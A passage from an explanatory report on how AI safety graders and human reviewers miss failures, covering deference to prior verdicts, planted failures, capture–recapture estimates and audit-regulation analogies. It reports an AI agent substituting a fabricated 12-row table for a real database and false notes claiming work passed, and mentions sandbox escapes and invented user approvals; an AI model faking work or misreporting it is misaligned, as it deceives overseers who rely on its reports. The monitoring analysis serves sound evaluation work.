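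Other reversals happened because the judge stopped checking too soon. One agent was supposed to analyze a database of 300,024 employees but instead analyzed a table of 12 that it had made up. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, found the substitution and rated the task 25% complete. When a note claimed that the work met every requirement, the judge stopped after 11 calls and rated it 95% complete. It had noticed that the agent seemed to have created its own data, but called this a minor concern.

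In a safety evaluation, a false note that work has passed is more dangerous than a false note that it has failed. False notes of failure overturned more correct verdicts on four of the five sets of tasks, but false notes of success still overturned 5% to 36% of correct verdicts, depending on the tasks. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average.

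Brown and colleagues tried several remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The best was a one-line instruction not to defer to any earlier verdict, which cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But the instruction also reduced useful corrections. When Sonnet had originally been wrong and the note was right, Sonnet corrected its verdict 30% of the time without the instruction and 12% with it. The researchers therefore argue for teaching judges to test earlier verdicts instead of ignoring them. An evaluator who wants a second opinion can avoid the problem more simply by not telling the second judge what the first one decided.

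### Judging before seeing the tool's verdict

People can protect their independence in the same way, by recording a judgment before they see the tool's. Many developers instead ask people to correct labels a machine has already assigned. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, by Dietz at the University of New Hampshire, argues that this invites rubber-stamping. People anchor on the machine's label, especially when short of time. If developers then use the corrected labels to improve the grader, it learns from judgments it has already influenced.

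Dietz cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. Wilks's audit experiment also suggests that hearing a verdict later is better.

However, the participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies gave their own answers first and still moved toward the AI when it was wrong. They were mostly guessing, because they had not yet done any research, so they had little reason to defend their answers. A reviewer who has read the whole transcript and noted specific evidence might be less likely to change a correct judgment. Shi and colleagues list judging first as a remedy still to be tested on tasks like theirs, particularly when the AI is highly confident but wrong.

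Having reviewers judge a case before they see the grader's verdict can be useful even if they later change their minds, provided the evaluator keeps their original answers. A third person can then examine the cases where the reviewer and the grader disagreed. Without that record, a reviewer who spotted a failure but changed their mind after seeing the grader's verdict looks the same as one who never noticed it.

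Hiding the grader's score is not enough if the reviewer can guess it. Someone who receives a batch of only passed transcripts can tell that the grader found nothing wrong with them. To keep the verdict hidden, the evaluator has to mix flagged and passed transcripts in one queue. This adds little reading if people were going to read both groups anyway, but reviewers can't see which passages the grader marked as suspicious until they have recorded their own verdict. In a transcript of 1,881 actions, like the one from Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident, that could add hours of work.

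Dietz acknowledges that grading without help is slow and tedious. People interpret a complicated rubric differently, overlook relevant details, and change their standards as they see more examples. Dietz proposes instead that experts decide which pieces of information matter for each task and that software find them in the AI's output.

The DeepMind results also favor giving people evidence without a verdict. A grader could pull out the passages relevant to each point of its rubric, for both passed and flagged transcripts, with its scores hidden from reviewers. This would save time, but reviewers would need to read beyond those passages in at least some transcripts, because a grader that missed a failure may also have missed the passage that shows it.

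Independent judgment is harder to justify where the tool is more accurate than the person. If people's verdicts had replaced the fact-checker's on every sentence in the DeepMind study, accuracy would have dropped from 87.7% to 80.6%, even with majority votes. Asking people only about the sentences where the fact-checker was unsure avoided this drop and left them 15% of the work. But judging by its overall score, the fact-checker made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences where it was more confident. People never looked at those sentences, so they had no chance to correct the errors there, which were more than half of the total.

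Software can't yet reliably choose between human and AI judgments. In Shi and colleagues' data, three unaided people and Sonnet disagreed about correctness on 28% of items, and the people were right in 45% of those cases. Choosing the right answer in every disagreement would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65% to 78%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources of human answers. Even with the best rule for choosing between the human and AI answers in each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found a smaller potential gain. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and combining human and AI judgments added 0.4 points to the AI's accuracy.

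Reviewers therefore shouldn't automatically overrule a grader when failures are rare. Suppose they read 5,000 of the passed transcripts in the earlier example and wrongly object to 5% of the acceptable ones. They would raise about 250 false objections, while the transcripts contain only about one real miss. Counting every objection as a failure would make the record much less accurate. Having a third person spend five minutes checking each objection would add about 21 hours to the 417 hours of reading.

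## How can an evaluator estimate what the tool and the reviewers both missed?

An evaluator can estimate the number of missed failures without finding them all. It can correct the grader's results for known error rates, plant failures and count how many the reviewers find, or compare two independent searches. Each method depends on an assumption that can be wrong without any sign in the result.

### Correcting the grader's failure rate

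A grader flags some real failures and some acceptable transcripts, so the share it flags is

flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example of 100,000 transcripts, the grader has 80% recall and 99% specificity, and it flags 1.079% of the transcripts. The formula gives 0.00079 ÷ 0.79, or 0.1%, which is correct.

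The estimate is correct only because the example supplies exact error rates. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity would make it useless. If the evaluator put specificity at 98.9%, the estimate would fall below zero, and at 99.1% it would be 0.23%.

In practice, evaluators estimate these rates from a *calibration set*, a group of items that both people and the grader have judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for the limited size of this set. Apart from small-sample adjustments, its 95% margin of error is

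1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*a* + *t*² × *r*(1 − *r*)/*f*] ÷ (*r* + *s* − 1)

Here *p* is the flagged rate among *n* transcripts, *t* is the estimated true rate, *r* is recall and *s* is specificity. The calibration set contains *a* acceptable transcripts and *f* failures. The table applies the formula to the example, with 100 known failures in the calibration set.

| Acceptable transcripts in the calibration set | Margin of error | Implied failures among 100,000 |
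|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±0.78 points | 0 to 880 |
| 10,000 | ±0.26 points | 0 to 360 |
| 100,000 | ±0.11 points | 0 to 210 |
| Error rates known exactly | ±0.08 points | 20 to 180 |

Even an evaluator who knew the error rates exactly couldn't tell whether there were 20 failures or 180, because the number of false alarms varies by chance from one set of transcripts to the next. The example's grader is also better than many. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a monitoring model that raised false alarms on 1% of items caught 39% of the misaligned ones on average.

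The correction works much better when failures are common. Suppose a grader flags 20% of transcripts for flattery, with 80% recall and 90% specificity. The corrected rate is 14%, and a calibration set of 200 flattering and 200 acceptable transcripts gives a range of about 9% to 20%.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the human labels would be more useful without the grader. On a set of chatbot comparisons, all seven AI judges they studied were too inaccurate for the correction to beat human labels alone, although the strongest came close. On an easier benchmark, a weaker judge was accurate enough. In the example of 100,000 transcripts, their formula gives the corrected estimate about 16 times the variance of an estimate based only on the same number of human labels from randomly chosen transcripts.

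Pinterest uses LLM labels to estimate the share of views that go to content violating its policies. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) note that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections wrong. They therefore tune the labeling model mainly to avoid false alarms. They correct the measured rate when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of it, or when the model's bias could be mistaken for a real trend. In the example, false alarms make up 93% of the flags, so the raw rate badly needs correcting, but the corrected rate is too imprecise to use.

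An evaluator can avoid most of this problem by having people read every flagged transcript. They then know which flags are false alarms and no longer need the specificity. If they judge the flags correctly, the estimate becomes

total failures = confirmed failures ÷ grader's recall

With 80 confirmed failures and 80% recall, the estimated total is 100 failures. If the evaluator measured that recall on 50 known failures, of which the grader caught 40, the uncertainty in recall alone gives a range of about 90 to 119, which is far narrower than the ranges in the table.

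Neither formula helps if the grader flags nothing, as Zhang and colleagues point out about the food-ordering agent's gate. Both formulas scale up the number of flags, so with no flags they give an estimate of zero.

### When the grader's error rates change

The correction allows the failure rate to differ between the calibration set and the test, but it assumes that the grader's recall and specificity stay the same. An evaluator who measures them on one model's transcripts and reuses them for the next model may get a badly wrong estimate of the failure rate.

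*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two models answered biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but an AI judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened this apparent gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Fiedler measures this ability with *Youden's J* (recall + specificity − 1), which is the denominator of the correction formula. J was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any error. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

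Another method, related to Kim's, did better by starting from human labels of each model's own answers and giving the judge little weight when it was unreliable. It correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 15 points instead of 4.8. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also favors such methods. In its simulations with 60% recall and specificity, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as theirs.

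Fiedler advises evaluators to report *J* and to be cautious when it is low. But a high *J* isn't enough when failures are rare. The grader in the example of 100,000 transcripts has a *J* of 0.79, higher than any in Fiedler's biology and math tests, and the correction still can't measure the failure rate.

In a safety evaluation, a new model might fail in subtler ways than the one before. If the grader's recall fell from 80% to 50% and the evaluator kept using the old figure, the evaluator would estimate 63 total failures from 50 confirmed ones, when there were 100. The new model would look safer partly because its failures were harder to detect.

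Human errors in the calibration set cause a similar problem. Suppose people find 50 failures in the set, the grader catches 40 of those, and both the people and the grader miss another 15. The grader's recall then appears to be 80% but is actually 62%. The evaluator can avoid this by creating failures itself and testing the grader and the reviewers on them.

### Planting known failures

Airports routinely test baggage screeners with *threat image projection*, in which software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When screeners suspect a threat, they press a button and immediately learn whether the software inserted it.

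An evaluator could mix transcripts with known failures into the ones its reviewers read. The estimate of their recall is simply

reviewers' recall = planted failures found ÷ planted failures read

If reviewers find 30 of 50, their recall is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 72%. The evaluator can then estimate the total number of real failures by dividing the number the reviewers found by their recall. In the earlier case, where people read all 98,921 passed transcripts and notice 12 of the 20 misses, the estimate is 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. The uncertainty in recall alone gives a range of about 17 to 26.

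Planting known failures also helps when reviewers find no real ones, because it measures what share of failures they notice. The earlier limit of 1% for a clean sample of 300 holds only if reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only 60%, the limit rises to about 1.7%.

These calculations assume that reviewers find planted and real failures equally often, so the evaluator has to choose its plants carefully. If the aim is to measure how well reviewers catch the grader's misses, the evaluator should run each plant through the grader first and use only those the grader passes. Otherwise, many of the plants will be obvious failures that the grader would have caught. Misses from earlier evaluations are good candidates, as long as the reviewers haven't seen them.

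The mix of planted failures also matters. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday digital tasks, measured its graders on 472 planted failures in which a claim lacked proper support. It compared a single-prompt grader with its full system.

| Planted failure | Single prompt caught | Full system caught |
|---|---|---|
| Citation from an unrelated website | 97% | 97% |
| Citation from the same website | 78% | 89% |
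| Changed value | 74% | 86% |
| Substituted person, place or other entity | 74% | 91% |
| All | 81% | 91% |

An evaluator who planted only citations from unrelated websites would have concluded that both graders were excellent and equally good. The full system also flagged 14 of 120 unaltered items, so false alarms are worth checking for too.

### Do planted failures measure the real skill?

Planted threats in airport X-ray images don't always look convincing. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged that 24% of a sample of planted images had visual flaws and 26% showed unrealistic scenarios. A knife that seems to float outside the bag shows that the threat was planted, as does a sentence in a transcript that doesn't match the model's usual style.

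Planted threats can still help compare screeners. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An earlier study had found a modest correlation between the two measures in one dataset and none in another.

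This evidence supports using planted failures to identify stronger and weaker reviewers. It doesn't establish that a reviewer who finds 60% of the planted failures will also find 60% of the real ones, and an evaluator needs that to estimate the total number of real failures. If the planted failures are easier to find than the real ones, the evaluator will overestimate recall and underestimate the number of failures left.

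Comparing individual reviewers takes more plants than measuring a team. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, for decisions that affect someone's job. By the formula they used, reaching 0.8 would take roughly 170 plants per screener, and reaching 0.9 would take roughly 390. The test must also be hard enough, because scores barely distinguish reviewers when nearly everyone finds nearly every plant.

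Planting can also change how people search. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and only 10% of the ordinary screens contained one. Adding 50 screens with planted targets to the 250 ordinary ones made students better at finding the real targets.

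When the students had to look for two letters, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the planted items. A later experiment suggested that planting worked by making targets seem more common, not just by giving feedback.

If this applies to transcripts, routine planting would make reviewers better at catching the kinds of failure the evaluator thought to plant. A reviewer who often sees invented user approvals may get better at spotting them but no better at noticing a sandbox escape. The evaluator should vary the planted failures, report recall separately for each kind, and keep planting as long as it relies on the measured recall.

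Adding 50 planted failures to 5,000 passed transcripts increases the reading by only 1%, or about four hours at five minutes per transcript. In the example, those 5,000 would contain only one real miss on average, so nearly every failure that reviewers found would be planted. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of planted transcripts and remove them before anyone calculates the model's failure rate.

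### Comparing two independent searches

An evaluator can't plant a kind of failure it hasn't thought of. It can instead have two people or teams search the same transcripts separately, then compare what they find. Ecologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate animal populations, and software engineers have used it since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. The formula is

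estimated total = found by the first search × found by the second ÷ found by both

Suppose the first search finds 60 failures, the second finds 40, and 30 failures are found by both. The second search found half of the first one's failures, so its recall is probably about 50%. If its 40 failures are half of the total, there are 80 failures in all. Together the searches found 70, which leaves about 10 that both missed.

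The formula assumes that finding a failure in one search doesn't make it any more or less likely to turn up in the other. The table shows what happens when that assumption is wrong. Each row has 80 actual failures, of which one search finds 60 and the other finds 40.

| How the second reviewer works | Found by both | Estimated total | Apparently missed | Really missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 30 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
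| After seeing the first reviewer's results | 38 | 63 | 1 | 18 |
| By looking for different kinds of failure | 20 | 120 | 40 | 0 |

A second reviewer who sees the first one's results tends to confirm them and look less carefully elsewhere. The overlap then rises from 30 to 38, and the estimated total falls to 63. The two searches now find only 62 different failures between them, so they miss more than before, yet by this estimate only one failure remains unfound.

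Dividing up the work makes the estimated total too high because reviewers find fewer of the same failures. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an experiment that searched for citations by label and by name. Authors usually need only one of the two, so the searches had little overlap and the estimate was too high. Mistaken matches inflated it further. Failures that one reviewer reports wrongly also inflate the estimate, so someone should confirm each reported failure before the evaluator applies the formula.

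Reviewers who never communicate can still miss the same failures because some failures are harder to see than others. Suppose 40 of the 80 failures are obvious and each reviewer finds 90% of them, while the other 40 are subtle and each reviewer finds 10%. Each reviewer finds 40 in total, and both find about 33 of the same failures. The formula estimates a total of 49, which implies that the reviewers missed about two, when they actually missed about 33.

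The two annotators found defects in 15 and nine of the ordering agent's conversations, with eight in common. The formula gives a total of about 17 defective conversations, one more than the 16 they found between them. They may have found nearly everything, or they may have noticed the same easy defects and missed the same hard ones.

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the method where the true number of actions was known. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while interrupting the software that delivered two of the logs, then estimated how many actions the agents had taken. A third record showed the system's final state.

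Comparing the logs with this final state gave a 95% interval that contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. When Theodoro compared only the two logs, which had lost records in the same outages, the interval contained the true number in 10 runs. These estimates were on average 54 actions too low, in runs of 316 to 353 actions, but their intervals were typically less than four actions wide, which made them look precise.

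A second search is therefore most useful if it works differently from the first. A second AI grader may add little. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three LLM judges checked 84 items that another kind of automated judge had got wrong with high confidence. They repeated its errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected by chance. An evaluator looking for break-ins like those of 2026 could have one team read transcripts while another starts from network logs.

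The method also needs a fair number of failures. If one search finds six failures and another finds four, with three in common, the estimate is a total of eight. With two in common it would be 12, and with four, six. Two people who each read the same 5,000 passed transcripts from the example would typically have at most one failure to compare.

### Which method to use

The best method depends on how common the failures are and whether the evaluator knows what they look like.

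| Situation | Method | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are common and there are too many flags to read | Correct the flagged rate | The grader makes different errors on the new model |
| Failures are rare but of a known kind | Read every flag and plant failures | The plants are easier to spot than real failures |
| The evaluator doesn't know what kinds of failure to expect | Compare two independent searches | Both searches miss the same failures |

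For rare failures, an evaluator can plant some for the grader and others for the reviewers. Suppose people read all 1,079 flagged transcripts in the example but recognize only 48 of the 80 real failures among them. The grader caught 40 of its 50 planted failures, and the reviewers found 30 of the 50 planted in the flagged queue. The estimated total is then

48 ÷ (0.8 × 0.6) = 100

Allowing for chance in both tests and in the 48 failures people found, the total number of failures is roughly 70 to 140. The evaluator would know that about half of the failures had gone unnoticed, but not which transcripts they were in. The estimate wouldn't cover failures that leave no evidence in the transcripts or that nobody thought to plant.

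Some AI researchers now publish what they know about their graders' errors. *AuAu* (2026), which tests language models for authoritarian leanings, corrects many of its results for the grader's error rates and includes the uncertainty of those rates in its intervals. *To Err Is Human* (2025) planted 90 mistakes in 15 research papers to measure an AI checker's recall.

AI evaluators don't seem to publish the same figure for their human reviewers. Some report how often people confirm what the software flagged, which measures precision. In *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026), a study of AI judges in biomedical research, a human reviewer confirmed 22 of 31 proposed problems, and reviewers added 79 concerns of their own. The study warns against treating those 79 as a measure of what the software missed, partly because nobody had established that the search for further problems was complete.

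Airports have for years measured their screeners by planting test threats for them to find, and European rules require extra training for those who score below a set threshold. An AI developer could begin by publishing, with each evaluation, how many failures it planted, what kinds they were, and how many its reviewers found.

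## What do regulators require of those who rely on automated checks?

Audit regulators expect firms to test their software before auditors use it, and they hold people responsible for the result. But their main rules and guidance on these tools don't require a firm to measure how many problems its software misses, or how many of those misses its reviewers catch. New AI laws don't clearly require AI developers to measure this either.

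Most of what audit regulators have published on AI is advice. In the UK, the binding rules are the auditing standards and ISQM (UK) 1, a separate standard on how firms manage quality. ISQM (UK) 1 requires a firm to obtain or develop suitable technology, maintain it and use it appropriately. The firm decides how to meet these requirements, and must document how it deals with the risk of not meeting them.

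### How British firms approve their tools

For its *Thematic Review* (2025), the FRC, the UK audit regulator, asked the country's six largest audit firms, including Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, how they *certify* tools, meaning how they approve them and keep them fit for use. All six tested tools before release, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected result or by reading its code, but some had no documented policy for this.

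Firms often tried a new tool on a few audits first, and some said they might pick lower-risk ones. This limits the harm if the tool fails. But lower-risk audits probably contain fewer misstatements, so a trial on them is less likely to reveal what the tool misses.

Only two firms stated a tool's limitations on the approval form. The others said they covered limitations in training or guidance where relevant. When an AI evaluation team writes a memo on how it built its grader, a list of known limitations may be the most useful part, because reviewers can use it to decide where to look.

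Some older tools had never gone through formal certification, and some firms exempted tools that only a few audit teams used. The firms acknowledged that AI tools carried risks their existing process might not address. They were planning changes, which the FRC urged them to make as soon as possible because auditors were already using AI tools.

Firms usually recertified a tool only when they changed it, and they generally relied on the tool's owner to notice when a change required a new check. Two firms had owners confirm every year whether anything significant had changed, and one recertified every tool at least every three years.

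That approach would work poorly for graders, because a grader's recall can fall when the model it grades changes. The FRC's later guidance also suggests recertifying a tool before a materially different use. Evaluators of AI models could treat each new model as a materially different use and measure the grader's errors again.

None of the six firms formally measured whether its tools improved audits. When they monitored tools, they mainly counted how many audit teams used the popular ones, typically for licensing. One firm reported usage against targets, which could encourage auditors to run a tool even when it doesn't help.

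This effect is hard to measure because a firm seldom learns which misstatements its audits missed. It also can't simply compare audits that used a tool with those that didn't, because auditors may choose the tool for clients whose records are better kept. But a firm could plant misstatements in a copy of a client's ledger and count how many its auditors find with and without the tool, much as researchers do.

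The FRC's evidence dates from 2024, when the six firms said they were looking to develop this kind of monitoring. Its 2026 guidance suggests that firms monitor patterns in how a tool fails and how it affects audit quality. The only reason it gives is that this "may provide valuable information", and it doesn't report whether any of the six has started.

### What the UK guidance asks auditors to do

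The review came out with the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), which covers how to document AI tools. *AI in audit* adds no new requirements, as the FRC (2025) said when announcing it. The firm should keep a central record of what a tool does, when staff may use it, why the firm is confident that it works, and how it trains staff to avoid automation bias. Auditors should note in the audit file which version they used, why it suited the client, how they made sure the input data was complete and accurate, and what they did with the output.

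A hypothetical example in the guidance is more useful to AI evaluators than the lists of documents. A retailer's auditors use an AI tool to flag unusual entries in the company's ledger, and they have to understand why it flagged each one. It flagged some because their amounts are uncommon for entries with that description at that time, but the auditors find that the amounts are correct.

The auditors realize from the false alarms that the entries the tool passed may be the strange ones. They examine other passed entries with the same description and find that the transactions were genuine but staff had recorded the description wrongly.

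A reviewer of AI transcripts could reason the same way. Suppose a grader flags a session because the model stopped to ask the user for permission, something it rarely does. If asking was right, the reviewer should look at the sessions in which the model didn't ask.

The firm in the example runs fixed rules alongside the AI, because the AI flags only entries that differ from the rest. If someone posts transactions to the wrong account all year, the AI may treat those entries as normal. A grader that flags unusual behavior would likewise tend to pass a failure that the model repeats in most sessions.

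The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers language models and systems that carry out several steps by themselves. It is non-binding and meant for the central teams that build a firm's tools. In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC called it the first such guidance from any audit regulator and said it was not a response to any deficiencies the FRC had identified.

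The FRC recommends testing tools on ordinary, unusual and varied cases, and on known weaknesses such as overconfidence. Reviewers should be competent enough to spot errors, know the tool's main weaknesses and watch for automation bias. They may need to form their own view before comparing it with the tool's output. The firm decides how many errors to tolerate and how much people should review.

These two decisions depend on each other. In one of the FRC's examples, a language model summarizes the minutes of a client's board meetings, and an auditor must also read them. The firm can therefore accept a less reliable summary than it otherwise would.

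Suppose the minutes contain 100 matters that bear on the audit and the summary leaves out 20. An auditor who notices 90% of the omissions misses two matters, while one who notices 50% misses ten. In experiments on audit files, reviewers rarely did better than 50%. A firm that assumes 90% when the true rate is 50% will approve a tool that isn't good enough. The guidance allows firms to offset a tool's weaknesses with human review but doesn't require them to measure how well the review works.

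In the FRC's other example, auditors never see most of the items the tool passes. The tool reads a client's sales contracts and scores each for the risk that the client has recorded revenue incorrectly. Auditors then test the contracts that score above a threshold. They don't have to review the tool's classifications one by one, but they should stay alert for signs that the contracts it passed are riskier than expected.

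This test can't find errors in the contracts that score below the threshold. The firm may learn about some of those errors from other audit work. Otherwise it relies on the tests it ran before the tool's release, which the FRC considers "a good proxy" for performance in real use. The proxy is less reliable when the test contracts differ from the client's.

The FRC comes close to asking for recall here. The firm tests the tool on contracts that show each risk indicator and checks how accurately the tool extracts the relevant terms. An evaluator could similarly test a grader on examples of every kind of failure in its rubric, but this wouldn't reveal failures that the rubric leaves out.

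### International and American rules

The British standards are based on those of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The IAASB's *Technology Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), which is explicitly non-authoritative, warns auditors about automation bias. In its example, a client's system shows much higher lumber costs than the year before. The auditor remembers hearing that lumber prices had been falling, but trusts the system because the client built it specifically to track costs.

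Some audit software requires an explanation only when an auditor changes a preset value, so accepting the value is the easiest choice. The IAASB suggests asking auditors instead to explain why the preset value is appropriate for the client. Evaluators could similarly ask reviewers for a reason when they agree with a grader that a transcript is acceptable, as well as when they dismiss a flag.

In another example, a garden center's auditors have software with 50 ready-made tests for suspicious ledger entries. A test for weekend entries is useless because the shop is open on weekends. But the shop closes in December and January, so the auditors write their own test for sales in those months, which they couldn't have found by running the standard tests more carefully.

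When a tool flags too many items, the IAASB's *FAQ* (2023) allows auditors to test a sample of them if they have a reasonable basis for drawing conclusions about the rest. Sampling works for estimating how many flags are correct, but it works badly for finding rare failures. In the earlier example of 1,079 flagged transcripts with 80 real failures, a random sample of 100 would contain only about seven of the failures.

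International standards may become more specific. The IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2026) lists the standards' unclear terms for automated tools as a high-priority issue. The board is examining it in its project on audit evidence.

The PCAOB's rules on what it calls *technology-assisted analysis* bind auditors of companies listed in the US. They apply to financial years starting on or after December 15, 2025, so 2026 is the first year they cover for companies that follow the calendar year. The older standards covered how auditors should handle a sample, but not what they should do about the items they identify when they test an entire population. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) explains that the amendments specify what auditors should consider when they investigate such items.

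An auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes must make sure it achieves each of them. The same rule would be useful in AI evaluation. An evaluator who reads flagged transcripts to find failures couldn't then use those transcripts alone to establish how common failures are.

The other change concerns electronic information that a company received from outside and passes on to its auditor. The PCAOB (2025) explains that auditors must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, and must also carry out tests. An outside evaluator who gets transcripts from a developer is in a similar position and could ask the same questions about missing or altered records.

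The amendments don't deal specifically with AI or with how firms judge whether a tool is suitable. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, says older standards still largely govern AI tools in auditing.

Much of the newer American material comes from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body. In October 2025 it published answers to technical questions about automated tools. RSM's *AICPA issues TQAs on use of technology* (2025) describes these answers as nonauthoritative. A year later the AICPA issued a practice aid, *AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors*, which is also guidance and doesn't change the standards.

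The AICPA's guidance puts most responsibility on the partner in charge of each audit. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* that partners should understand the AI tools their teams use, confirm that the firm has approved them, and make sure that staff use them appropriately. A partner could do all of this without knowing the tools' error rates. Bacudo (2026) adds in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* that the institute plans more detailed advice on evaluating evidence when a client uses AI.

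### Which rules apply to AI evaluation?

None of these audit rules applies to safety tests of AI models. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal rule on deference to automated output. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output.

The EU AI Act defines high-risk systems mainly by their use, in areas such as hiring, policing and education. A system that marks students' exams generally counts as high-risk, but one that grades an AI model's transcripts in a safety test isn't on the list. Under the Act as adopted, most duties for high-risk systems were to start in August 2026, though the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them.

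Article 14 also contains a much stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This protects people from false matches but doesn't help when the system misses someone, because there is no match to verify.

Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial tests. A developer that never checks its grader's recall might struggle to defend its methods as state of the art, but the article doesn't mention graders.

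Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If the auditors only compare a developer's conduct with its own published safety policy, they will not examine grader recall unless the policy promises to measure it.

Among voluntary standards, the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closest to calling for that figure. It recommends that organizations evaluate and document how effective their testing methods are, but lets them choose the measure. A developer could therefore report only how often its grader agrees with people, a rate that can be high even when recall is low.

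| Rule or guidance | Binding? | What the tool misses | What reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRC guidance on newer AI tools | No | Recommends tests but no specific measure | No measure |
| IAASB answers on automation bias | No | No measure | No measure |
| PCAOB amendments | Yes | No measure among the listed changes | No measure among the listed changes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Providers must declare accuracy (Article 15) | No measure |
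| NIST framework | No | Effectiveness of tests, by any measure | No specific measure |

### Should AI evaluators adopt audit rules?

The best argument for adopting audit rules is that they would prevent some ordinary mistakes with little extra work. Gray Swan's mislabeled test runs came from a changed default setting, and someone recording the tool's settings for each evaluation might have caught the change. If a named person had to approve every grader, that person would have to ask what the grader had missed in testing.

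The FRC also holds audit firms and the partners who sign audits accountable whatever tools they use. Under a similar rule, a developer's reviewers who sign off on a risk verdict couldn't excuse a missed failure by pointing out that the grader passed it. This might make them read more of the transcripts it passed, though it could also make them more reluctant to report failures they notice after signing.

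One argument against AI developers copying audit firms' certification of tools is that its benefits are largely assumed. Regulators have described how firms certify tools, but the firms haven't measured whether the tools improve audits, so those records don't show how much certification helps. Another argument is that models and graders change faster than accounting software, so detailed rules could soon be out of date. The FRC has a similar concern about AI in auditing and has kept its guidance non-prescriptive.

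Long guidance also takes up time that a small evaluation team could use to read transcripts. ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), from the English accountants' institute, advises auditors to start with the worked examples because the FRC's guidance takes time to digest.

The greater danger is that documentation replaces examination. The FRC warns in its 2025 guidance that excessive documentation takes time away from work that would improve audits more. Its 2020 review found that firms recorded that staff had opened a tool, but little about what the tool contributed. An AI developer could have a complete file on its grader, including approvals, version numbers and training records, while nobody reads the transcripts that the grader passed.

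An annual audit could make this worse if the auditors mostly check the file. Documents are easier to inspect than transcripts, and the auditors in Mauldin and Wolfe's experiment preferred familiar documents even when those couldn't contain the missing costs. METR's investigation of the 2026 intrusions is closer to a real examination because METR had access to transcripts and staff.

Evaluators could avoid much of this by adopting few documentation rules and adding a requirement, which auditing lacks, to measure recall, the share of failures that are caught. The outside auditor would choose which failures to plant and keep them secret until the developer's grader and reviewers had finished. Otherwise the developer could plant obvious failures and report an excellent result. The auditor would also need to change the failures every year, since a developer that had seen last year's set could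 train its grader to catch them.
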